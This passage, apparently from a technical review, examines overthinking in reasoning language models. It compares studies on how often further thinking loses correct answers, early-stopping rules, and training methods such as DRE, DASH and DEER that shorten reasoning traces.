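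The habit explanation more easily explains why a model would check an answer it has already settled on. But if the habit were a fixed routine, R1 would reconsider about as often in confident traces as in others, and it reconsidered about half as often in the confident ones. The looser version of the habit explanation, in which cues in the text trigger the checking, can explain this difference if easy questions produce fewer cues.

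The length explanation predicts little about confidence, so these results are at most weak evidence for or against it. If training never penalized extra tokens, it did little to teach the model to link a sign that its answer was right with the end-of-thinking token. The information could then sit unused in the hidden states, as Zhang and colleagues believe it does, and the short traces that Huang and colleagues found could remain probable overall but rarely sampled. A learned habit would leave the same evidence, so probing a finished model cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

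## Does further thinking improve answers or damage them?

Reflection raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points in the models that Kang and colleagues tested. That is a net figure, so the models could have reached and then lost many correct answers. Checking for too long is a serious mistake if further thinking often destroys correct answers, but if that rarely happens, it does little harm beyond wasting tokens.

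Two 2026 studies measured how often reasoning models reach a correct answer and then lose it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues) found that Qwen3 lost a correct answer on a third of the competition problems it was given. Zhou and colleagues found that small reasoning models did so in about 3% of their traces.

### Correct answers that models lose

Caldarella and colleagues call overthinking verbose if the model still ends with the correct answer, and harmful if it ends with a wrong one. To tell these apart, they cut each trace before any thinking and at every line break. At each cut, they forced an answer by inserting the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the opening of a final answer, which the model completed. The optimal length is the trace's length at the earliest cut where the model's answer matches the answer key.

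Most of the experiments used five vision-language models on six sets of questions about images. Stopping the models at the optimal length gave scores nearly 10 points higher on average than letting them decide when to stop. The gap ranged from 3.9 points, for DualMind-VLM on the diagram questions of AI2D, to 23.3 points, for R1-VL on the mathematics problems of MathVision. (The abstract gives the maximum as 21.) Many questions needed no thinking. VL-Rethinker scored 62.7% on MMStar without thinking and 63.0% with it, but 76.7% when stopped at the optimal length.

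They also tested two models on text questions, with these results:

| Test set | Model | No thinking | Full trace | Optimal length | Steps in full trace | Steps at optimal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3 | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
| GPQA | InternS1 | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| AIME 2025 | InternS1 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

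The accuracy gap between the full trace and the optimal length is the share of questions with harmful overthinking, because a question counts as correct at the optimal length if cutting the trace at any point gives the right answer. The AIME results may cover only 12 of the test's 30 problems for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1, since their scores are all multiples of 1/12 and 1/18 respectively.

Caldarella and colleagues also had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last correct cut with the final trace in 4,842 harmful cases from the vision-language models. It attributed most of the losses to misread images or faulty logic, and arithmetic was not the leading cause for any model on any test. In one example, a model correctly counted six bricks, then wrote that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five.

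### The best of several hundred answers

Each forced answer gives the model another chance to be right. Qwen3's AIME traces averaged about 370 steps, so the score at the optimal length uses the best of hundreds of answers, while the ordinary score counts only the last.

Suppose a model is guessing among four options, and its forced answer moves through three of them during the trace. The correct option is among those three 75% of the time and is the last one 25% of the time. On half of such questions, the forced answer is correct at some point but wrong at the end, and this method would record harmful overthinking even though the model was only guessing.

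*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer changed briefly and then reverted about three times per trace.

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), an audit of early-stopping methods, has the same problem. It compares full traces with an oracle that picks, for each question, the smallest token budget at which the model answers correctly. On mathematics and science, the oracle raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 82.4% to 89.4%. On tests of factual accuracy, it raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter distilled R1 from 54.0% to 73.0%, though the same model scored 49.4% with no thinking. Most of the factual questions have only two possible answers, and on those the oracle is right whenever the model's answer changes between budgets.

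Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck can't explain their results. Among the questions that models solved at some point, harmful overthinking occurred on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice questions. Lucky guesses should produce the opposite pattern. This is a good argument against blind guessing, but the two formats used different questions. The free-form questions may have been harder or led to longer traces, giving models more opportunities to lose a correct answer.

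### The answer now and the answer later

Zhou and colleagues compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The commitment, $\pi$, is the chance that the answer would be right if the model stopped there. The verdict, $\Phi$, is the chance that the final answer will be right if the model continues.

In one example, two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer if they continue. The answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second, so stopping now raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first and lowers it by 25 in the second. A probe that predicts only the final outcome would give both traces the same score, although it would be better to stop the first and continue the second.

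Tracking that forecast over time doesn't show whether further thinking is harmful. An accurate forecast already accounts for everything the model might still write, including any damage, so on average its next value equals its present one. In the first trace, the forecast could stay at 50% until the end while the quality of the current answer falls from 75% to 50%.

If each token has a price $\lambda$ and the model is expected to write $K$ more tokens, then

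$$\text{value of continuing} = \Phi - \pi - \lambda K.$$

Suppose the second trace needs another 10,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, continuing is worth 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. With three times that penalty, it is worth −0.05, so the model should stop even though continuing would make its answer more likely to be right. In the first trace, continuing has a negative value even with no penalty.

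### Continuing from a correct answer

To measure the loss, Zhou and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 on MATH500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per trace. Every 512 tokens, they copied the text and forced an answer in the copy, so the original trace continued undisturbed. They took the first checkpoint with a correct answer in each trace if it came within the first 2,048 tokens. This gave 379 checkpoints, chosen without regard to how the original trace ended. They generated four new continuations from each.

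The available answer was right at all 379 points, so continuing could only lower accuracy. It lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 5.2. All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points, and two or more lost it at only 13.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. When Zhou and colleagues generated eight fresh traces for each of 367 harder problems, ten problems accounted for 40% of the traces that reached a correct answer early but ended wrong. Chance also played a part. Of the new continuations from the 12 points where the original trace had gone on to a wrong answer, 47.9% ended correctly, compared with 98.0% of those from the other points.

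This experiment leaves out the main benefit of thinking, that a model can correct a wrong answer. *VERS* (2026) measured both effects together on 387 questions. It treated an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed, which typically took about 540 tokens. Returning the settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy, 13.7 points lower than letting the model continue.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues inserted a misleading sentence at 90 of the correct points. It announced an error and gave a wrong number as the correct answer. When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right only 32.2% of the time and repeated the wrong number 64.4% of the time. But when it continued thinking, its final answer was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues found that models often questioned correct solutions inserted into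 their traces. Here, a similar tendency protected the model from a wrong answer.

The result is also a reason to be cautious about forced answers, which can copy the last number in the text. If a researcher forces an answer after every line, a number mentioned in passing can make the model look right or wrong for a line or two.

### Why accuracy falls among traces that are still running

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens, averaging over the traces still running at each length. Models tend to finish easy problems early, so the traces still running at long lengths come disproportionately from hard problems. The curve commonly falls at these lengths, and it could do so even if further thinking did no damage.

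Suppose ten traces are still running at 2,000 tokens, and seven of them would give the right answer if stopped there. Five of those seven then finish. By 3,000 tokens, the other two are still correct, and one of the three wrong traces has become correct.

| | At 2,000 tokens | At 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Traces still running | 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy among traces still running | 70% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the five longest traces | 40% | 60% |
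| Accuracy of all ten traces | 70% | 80% |

Accuracy among the running traces falls by 10 points even though no answer got worse and one got better. Zhou and colleagues split such a change into the change within the same traces and the effect of other traces finishing:

$$(60\% - 40\%) + (40\% - 70\%) = 20 - 30 = -10 \text{ points}.$$

They applied this calculation to six models on the harder MATH500 problems. These are the changes in accuracy between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points:

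| Model | Traces still running | Change within the same traces | Effect of traces finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

Traces that continued got better in every model. Raising the token limit for the smallest distilled model from 4,096 to 16,384 also increased its accuracy from 75.7% to 80.9%, but the share of traces that lost an early correct answer rose from 2.5% to 3.3%.

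The same selection effect may distort one of Caldarella and colleagues' results. They report that the chance of an answer still being correct falls to about 20% some 100 steps after the first correct answer, but their vision-language models' traces averaged about 17 steps. If the calculation at each step includes only traces that are still running, the 20% figure comes from a few unusually long traces, in which the model was probably struggling.

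Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing positions within the same trace. They generated eight answers at each of several random positions and fitted the best curve that never falls. Correctness dropped at later positions by more than their model of random variation predicted, so some of the losses are real. The test doesn't compare these drops with gains, so it doesn't show whether further thinking does harm overall.

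### What a perfect stopping rule would gain

Zhou and colleagues also tested a perfect stopping rule, which uses the right answer to stop each trace at its earliest correct checkpoint. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one, while using 39% fewer tokens. The gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points equal two traces out of 110 and two out of 80, so the estimates are imprecise. But they suggest that early stopping is mainly worthwhile for the tokens it saves.

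Stopping rules that don't use the answer key did worse. Zhou and colleagues replayed 44 versions of these rules on the smaller model's traces and 21 on the larger model's, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when two checkpoints in a row gave the same answer cut the smaller model's average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%. That trade is worthwhile only if the penalty per token is more than 0.118/1,183, or about 0.0001, which is ten times the penalty in the earlier worked example. Some published rules check the trace at every step, so checkpoints 512 tokens apart are too coarse to test them fairly.

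Caldarella and colleagues saw a similar loss when they stopped each trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. Average length fell from 17.2 to 8.9 steps, and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. Harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which suggests that some traces would have recovered a lost answer if they had continued.

### Do the two studies conflict?

| | Caldarella and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
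|---|---|---|
| Models | Five vision-language models, Qwen3 and InternS1 | Six language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Problems | Questions about images, GPQA, AIME 2025 | MATH500 and OlympiadBench |
| Forced answers | At every line break | Every 512 tokens |
| Correct answer lost | About 4% to 23% of image questions and 20% to 33% of text questions | About 2% to 4% of traces |

The numbers differ by up to a factor of ten, but they measure different things. Caldarella and colleagues count a loss whenever any forced answer was right and the final one was wrong, even if the right answer lasted only one line. Zhou and colleagues check less often and count only correct answers that appear in the first 2,048 tokens.

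Checking more often finds more losses. In one set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues counted five losses with checkpoints either 1,024 or 512 tokens apart, and seven with checkpoints 256 tokens apart. The two additional traces held a correct answer only briefly, between two of the wider-spaced checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the spacing from 1,024 tokens to 512 raised the count from three to nine out of 262. Nobody has measured how many losses a check at every line would find.

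The tasks probably explain some of the difference too. A model that looks at an image again can misread it, which can't happen on a text problem. Zhou and colleagues found no losses on AIME 2024, but only 12 of the 120 traces had an early correct answer, so their result is weak evidence about problems as hard as the AIME 2025 set.

Researchers could test this directly by generating new continuations from the first correct answers that Caldarella and colleagues found. If most continuations kept the answer, the large gaps would come mainly from picking the best of many forced answers. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that further thinking rarely loses a correct answer is stronger for small models on MATH500-style problems, and the rate for image questions and harder problems remains uncertain.

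### Why free thinking gives little reason to stop

Suppose tokens are free and a model cares only about accuracy. Let $p$ be the chance that its current answer is right, $l$ the chance that continuing loses a right answer, and $r$ the chance that continuing corrects a wrong one. Continuing changes its expected accuracy by

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,l.$$

With Zhou and colleagues' average loss of 0.036, a model that is 50% confident should continue if it has more than a 3.6% chance of correcting a wrong answer. At 90% confidence, it would need more than a 32% chance. Above about 96.5% confidence, the model should stop even if continuing would correct every wrong answer.

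But the average loss overstates the risk on a typical problem. At 348 of the 379 points, no continuation lost the answer, so $l$ is probably close to zero there. Even a small chance of finding an error then makes continuing worthwhile. On 2 plus 3, both $l$ and $r$ are close to zero, so a model that maximized accuracy alone would have no reason to stop after one solution rather than write thirteen.

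Whether a model should keep checking depends heavily on how often further thinking destroys correct answers. If it destroyed a fifth of them, a model with 90% confidence would maximize its accuracy by always stopping. At the much lower rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, long checking barely lowers such a model's accuracy.

Under a reward like R1-Zero's, a model that maximized the reward perfectly might therefore still check its answers at great length. A model with a very high acceptance threshold, a learned checking habit, or training that favoured long answers would do the same, so the amount of checking can't show which explanation is right. Raising the per-token penalty would be more informative, because a model with a fixed threshold would not change its behaviour in response, as in the earlier worked example.

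## What happens when training or decoding is changed

A token price would help to separate a fixed threshold from the other explanations, and so would three other changes. A developer can remove the text after the first correct answer from the training examples, correct the length arithmetic in GRPO, or have software end the thinking early. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change | Acceptance threshold | Learned habit | Training that favours length |
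|---|---|---|---|
| Training adds a token price | Little change | Shorter traces only if some sampled responses already skip the checks | Shorter traces |
| Training removes text after the first correct answer | Little change, because the model is no more confident than before | Far fewer checks | Fewer checks if training also prefers the shorter text |
| Training uses the corrected length arithmetic | No change | Little change | Shorter wrong answers |
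| Software ends the thinking early | More reasoning in the reply when confidence is low | More reasoning in the reply whatever the confidence | No clear prediction |

The threshold column assumes that training doesn't change the threshold. If training lowers it, almost any retraining will make the model stop sooner, so a shorter trace alone can't rule out the threshold explanation.

Researchers have already tested the corrected arithmetic. Wrong answers became shorter under GRPO, as the length explanation predicts, but responses became longer under GSPO. Newer experiments mainly concern the other three changes.

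### Retraining QwQ on shortened solutions

Chen and colleagues retrained QwQ-32B-Preview on shortened versions of its own correct responses. One version ended after the first correct solution, another ended after the second so that one round of reflection remained, and a third ended before the first solution that repeated an earlier method. They trained the model with SimPO, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The shortened response was the preferred one, and the rejected one was the longest of the ten responses QwQ had written for the problem.

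These are the results on MATH500, with one run that used the shortest complete response as the preferred example:

| Preferred example | Solutions in the example | Solutions after training | Tokens after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original QwQ) | n/a | 3.2 | 2,408 | 93.0% |
| Shortest complete response | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1,872 | 92.4% |
| First correct solution and one reflection | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1,331 | 92.8% |
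| Solutions with new methods | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1,286 | 91.8% |
| First correct solution only | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1,016 | 91.0% |

Chen and colleagues adopted the version with one reflection. They write that it cut tokens on MATH500 by 48.6%, but the reduction calculated from their results table is 44.7%. The 48.6% figure matches their result on ASDIV, a set of elementary-school problems.

After training, QwQ wrote about as many solutions as its training examples contained. With one reflection in the examples, it averaged 1.7 to 2.0 solutions on each of five test sets, from ASDIV to AIME 2024. The habit explanation predicts this, whereas a model that checked until it reached a fixed confidence should have written more solutions on AIME, where a first answer is much less likely to be right.

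However, the preferred examples with one reflection averaged 879 tokens and the rejected ones 2,259, so QwQ could have learned to prefer short text in general as well as to stop after a correct answer. The run with complete responses suggests that the general preference matters, because it cut tokens by 22% without removing any text from the examples. Fine-tuning QwQ on the same short responses, with no rejected examples, cut tokens by only 2%. Chen and colleagues don't report fine-tuning on the shortened examples alone, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

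Compared with stopping at the first correct solution, one reflection used 315 more tokens and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, so it is worthwhile if the penalty per token is below 0.018/315, or about 0.00006. The original QwQ used another 1,077 tokens and gained 0.2 points, or one problem out of 500, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is below about 0.000002. At the penalty of 0.00001 in the earlier worked example, an optimal searcher would keep the first reflection and drop the rest.

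On AIME 2024, the retrained model used 46% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one problem out of 30. That sample is too small to tell whether the shorter traces hurt accuracy on hard mathematics.

### Editing responses during reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues worked on an already trained model, whereas Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, intervened during reinforcement learning.

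When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with R1-Zero's recipe, words associated with checking became more common both before and after the first correct answer. Among responses to the same question, the right ones repeated their final answer more often than the wrong ones, so GRPO would reinforce the repetition along with the solution. Wrong responses may repeat their answers less often because they spend more of their text searching for one, but GRPO would still reinforce the repetition.

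This gives the length explanation a way to account for checks after a correct answer, which the division by length does not.

Wei and colleagues call their remedy Dynamic Rollout Editing (DRE). The model writes four responses to each question. A program scans the thinking sentence by sentence for the first point where it can extract the correct answer. From there, it adds the words "Final Answer" after successive sentences until the model states the correct answer and closes its thinking. The program cuts the trace at that point, has the model write a new reply, and checks that reply too. If any step fails, it uses an unedited copy of the response.

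Training then compares the four originals with their four counterparts. An edited response scores 1, a correct unedited response scores 0, and a wrong response scores −1. If all four originals are right and all four edits pass the checks, the average score and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each edited response has an advantage of +1 and each original −1. Ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal from this group, because every response would earn the same reward. DRE applies the negative advantage only to the original's text after the cut, so it doesn't discourage the reasoning that produced the answer.

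Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and tested them on three years of AIME, GPQA-Diamond and programming problems. They compared DRE with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus a length reward, which adds 0.5 to the score of the shortest response in a group if it is correct and subtracts 0.5 from the longest. These are the average thinking tokens, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with length reward | DRE |
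|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 (71.8%) | 16,739 (71.5%) | 17,051 (70.5%) | 12,545 (72.3%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 (63.6%) | 13,365 (63.2%) | 13,030 (62.6%) | 10,572 (63.9%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 (80.8%) | 13,238 (78.7%) | 13,710 (79.1%) | 10,979 (79.8%) |

The length reward is similar to a per-token penalty, and it had little effect. Traces were 2% to 6% shorter than before training, and for two of the three models they were longer than with plain GRPO. A fixed threshold would explain this result, but so would a habit so strong that, as Ding and colleagues argued, training has no short alternative to reward. DRE writes the short alternative itself, and traces became 22% to 28% shorter.

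The size of that cut depends partly on how Wei and colleagues chose which version of each model to test. For DRE, they took the first version whose complete thinking on a validation set was shorter than the original model's average distance to its first correct answer, which guarantees a large reduction. For the other methods, they took the version after 100 training steps, or an earlier one if training collapsed.

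DRE also acts on two possible causes at once. It shows the model examples of stopping soon after a correct answer, which should help if the habit explanation is right. It also scores these examples above equally correct longer ones, which in effect penalizes each token after the answer. Scoring edited and unedited correct responses equally would isolate the effect of the examples, but the ablations that Wei and colleagues report remove other parts of the method.

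On a selection of AIME 2024 problems, most of the reduction came after the first correct answer. When Wei and colleagues removed the protection for the reasoning before the cut, that reasoning shrank the most and accuracy later declined. General pressure to write less would probably also shorten the useful part of the trace. A lower threshold for accepting an answer would leave the text before the first correct answer alone, as a changed habit would, so the location of the savings fits either explanation.

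The training that taught the models to stop used only mathematics problems, but the effect carried over to other subjects. Thinking fell by 23% to 30% on GPQA-Diamond and by 8% to 17% on programming. The weaker effect on programming suggests that what the models learned depends partly on the style of mathematical traces, though programming traces may also contain less unnecessary thinking.

### Giving separate credit to each stretch of a trace

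DRE discards what the model wrote after its first correct answer. DASH, the method in *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026), keeps the whole trace. It compares each candidate answer in the trace with the answer key, and gives the stretch of text ending in that answer positive credit if the answer is right and negative credit if it is wrong.

If a trace states the right answer three times and then switches to a wrong one, GRPO would penalize every token, including those that produced the right answer. DASH gives weak positive credit to the text before the first answer, positive credit to the confirmations that shrinks with each repetition, and negative credit to the text that abandons the answer. It also scores the whole trace above one that never reached the right answer, by a margin that shrinks as the text after the switch gets longer.

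Lee and colleagues trained Nvidia's 4-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano model on 16,500 mathematics problems. They used GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the version with corrected length arithmetic, each with and without DASH. Another control added a bonus of up to 0.2 for short correct responses. These are the accuracies:

| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
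| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 57.0% |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5% | 56.6% | 58.5% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.1% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.5% |

DASH raised the average in both cases, but by only 0.5 and 1.3 points. *Know When to Stop* concludes that DASH had the best accuracy on AIME 2025, but Dr. GRPO alone scored 2.8 points higher. On the easier MATH500 problems, DASH lowered accuracy by 1.7 points compared with the original model. Adding DASH to GRPO also helped two models from other families, by 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and 4.1 points for a 14-billion-parameter Phi model.

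DASH changed how the model reasoned more than how much it wrote. Its responses differed in length from Dr. GRPO's by only 0.03%. Phrases marking an abandoned approach fell from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while phrases pointing out a contradiction rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a move from cycling through approaches to finding and fixing errors. Counting phrases is a crude measure, since the abandonment list includes "alternatively", which can also introduce a sensible change of method.

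The unchanged length is what we would expect if the habit explanation is right. DASH still rewards each check that confirms the right answer, though by less each time, so it does little to discourage checking. It does discourage switching from a right answer to a wrong one, which is closer to the behaviour that changed.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of dividing the credit. In the version built on GRPO, the penalty for a bad stretch also grows with its length, and removing that growth lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points. Removing the higher score for traces that had once reached the right answer lowered it by 2.9 points, the largest drop of any ablation. Both features make the reward depend on length. For Dr. GRPO, Lee and colleagues turned off the growing penalty but kept the higher score.

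### Ending the thinking from outside

Software can also try to end a model's reasoning without retraining by inserting the end-of-thinking token at a chosen point, after which the model should write its reply. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that some models keep reasoning inside the reply and then produce a second end-of-thinking token before they answer. The researchers call this spurious termination.

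They tested four models on four mathematics sets and GPQA-Diamond, using two published stopping rules. DEER stops the model when it is confident enough in a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops it when successive trial answers agree. These are the averages for DEER:

| Model | Replies with a second end-of-thinking token | Thinking tokens, full / stopped | Reply tokens, full / stopped | Accuracy, full / stopped |
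|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 5,635 / 4,157 | 769 / 1,059 | 51.7% / 42.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 5,510 / 3,743 | 822 / 917 | 83.5% / 82.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 4,156 / 3,262 | 547 / 1,252 | 76.9% / 73.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 4,868 / 2,707 | 636 / 2,282 | 83.1% / 83.2% |

With DynaSoR, the rate of this behaviour was 28.4% for the 14-billion-parameter distilled R1, 22.8% for QwQ, and under 3% for the other two models. None of the four models did it when they ended their thinking themselves.

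The longer replies cancel much of the reduction in thinking. DEER shortened QwQ's thinking by 44%, but the combined length of thinking and reply fell by only 9%. For the larger distilled R1, thinking fell by 22% and the combined length by 4%.

The extra text looks like the reasoning that the software interrupted. On AIME 2024, when the larger distilled R1 produced a second token, it typically wrote 4,674 tokens before it, including 22 uses of "wait", and 463 tokens after it, with no "wait". The more thinking the software had saved, the longer the model tended to continue (correlation 0.67).

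The threshold and habit explanations both predict that a model will resume after an early stop, but they differ on when. DEER stops a model early only when the model's confidence in its trial answer is high, yet QwQ still resumed in a third of cases. This favours the habit explanation, unless QwQ's threshold is higher than DEER's. QwQ also resumed in 60.3% of cases when it had to reply without any thinking, while the other three models did so in at most 3.4%. Koh and colleagues attribute this to a pattern QwQ learned in training.

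QwQ also resumed more often on harder problems. It resumed on 9.6% of the grade-school GSM8K problems and 50.0% of the AIME problems. This favours the threshold explanation, since a routine that ignored the problem would have resumed about equally often on both. But the comparison is confounded, because interruptions that remove more reasoning also cause more resumption, and hard problems have longer traces to remove.

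Koh and colleagues then increased the attention that the model gave to the inserted token while it wrote its reply. For the larger distilled R1 with DEER, the rate of second tokens fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, the average reply shrank from 1,252 tokens to 667, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%. But on 99 MATH500 problems where the model had originally resumed its reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. The model had resumed on those problems because DEER had stopped it before it finished its work.

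Two controls by Koh and colleagues help explain what makes a model stop. Preventing the model from writing a second end-of-thinking token lengthened its replies to 2,189 tokens and lowered accuracy to 69.4%, so the second token itself was not the problem. When they put a phrase announcing the final answer before the inserted end-of-thinking token, second tokens almost disappeared (0.1%), replies shrank to 444 tokens, and accuracy was 74.6%. In ordinary traces, the model usually writes its boxed answer just before it stops thinking. This agrees with the LessWrong experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, where stating its own answer made the model stop.

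Forced answers are less reliable when the experimenter inserts only the token, because the model may go on reasoning in its reply. Adding a phrase that announces the answer, as Caldarella and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

Stopping a model from outside also compares poorly with retraining it. Wei and colleagues ran DEER on their three Qwen3 models, leaving out the programming problems. It saved 1% to 12% of the thinking tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.4 points. DRE saved 25% to 31% and changed accuracy by −1.3 to +0.7 points. Zhou and colleagues' replayed stopping rules saved tokens but lowered accuracy, much as DEER did.

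### Less overthinking, worse answers to hard problems

If one threshold controls when a model stops on all problems, lowering it should reduce checking on easy problems but also make the model stop too early on hard ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that can test this. Its easy part has 1,327 simple questions from 72 subjects and 133 easy competition problems. Its hard part has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 problems from recent mathematics competitions.

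Aggarwal and colleagues use "underthinking" to mean giving wrong answers to problems that need long reasoning. This definition covers more than abandoning a promising line of thought, because a model can fail these problems without ever having a good idea.

They tested five published methods for shortening reasoning, using models that other researchers had already trained. One of the methods appears with both base models, which gives six combinations:

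| Model and method | Easy: tokens | Easy: accuracy | Hard: tokens | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 | 91.5% | 11,763 | 23.6% |
| with VeriThinker | 689 | 91.9% | 5,954 | 19.4% |
| with SB-DS | 110 | 82.2% | 3,155 | 14.5% |
| with L1 | 1,037 | 91.1% | 2,853 | 21.8% |
| with AdaptThink | 211 | 90.8% | 10,224 | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1% | 13,858 | 47.7% |
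| with model merging | 1,024 | 97.6% | 11,738 | 46.5% |
| with L1 | 867 | 97.5% | 4,867 | 34.6% |

Accuracy on the hard part fell in five of the six combinations, by 1.2 to 13.1 points, which is consistent with both a single lowered threshold and a uniform penalty per token. A model penalized for every token will stop earlier everywhere and lose the most accuracy where long reasoning helps most. L1 and AdaptThink both include length in the training reward, so for these two the penalty is at least as natural an explanation as the lowered threshold.

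AdaptThink is the exception, cutting tokens by 82% on easy questions and 13% on hard ones while raising accuracy on the hard ones by 1.8 points. So it is possible to reduce overthinking without losing accuracy on hard problems, and whatever controls when the model stops can't be one fixed setting applied equally to every question.

The benchmark makes losses on hard problems likely because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only tasks on which Qwen3-1.7B with thinking beat the much larger Qwen3-235B without thinking by more than 10 points. Almost any method that shortens reasoning should lower accuracy on such tasks. The models date from 2025, so the results may not apply to newer ones.

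Changing the prompt had a milder effect than retraining. When Aggarwal and colleagues told Qwen3 models not to overthink, tokens on the easy part fell by 23% with no change in accuracy, though the models still averaged 1,147 thinking tokens on simple questions. On the hard part, tokens fell by 6% and accuracy fell from 43.1% to 42.0%.

Other results from the easy part support the idea that cues in the text trigger extra reasoning. Adding irrelevant options to a multiple-choice question lengthened the thinking by about 42 tokens per option. Questions with numerical answers also produced much more thinking than other simple questions, and for four of the five models this thinking did not improve accuracy. An irrelevant option should hardly affect a model's confidence in the right answer, so the extra text is easier to explain as a learned response to how the question looks.

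### Effort settings and answer thrashing

Outsiders can't run most of these experiments on hosted models, but some, such as Claude Opus 4.6, have an effort setting that adjusts how much the model thinks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that higher effort can help but risks overthinking, often turning "I don't know" into a wrong answer. If so, more thinking in those cases makes the model more willing to answer but no more likely to be right. This is a commentator's summary, though, and it doesn't show where in the hidden trace the change happens.

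In a rarer failure, a model continues after it has already worked out the answer. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case where the model's reasoning gives 405 or 810 milliwatts but the model repeatedly writes 81.0. It even writes that it keeps giving the wrong number. The model usually recovers but occasionally stops trying and returns an empty answer. Something similar happened with a variable name in a program.

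If a model stops when the answer it writes matches the one it has worked out, a persistent mismatch like this would keep it from stopping. But answer thrashing is far too rare to account for ordinary overthinking. According to the summary's estimates, it occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts and is about 70% less frequent in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6.
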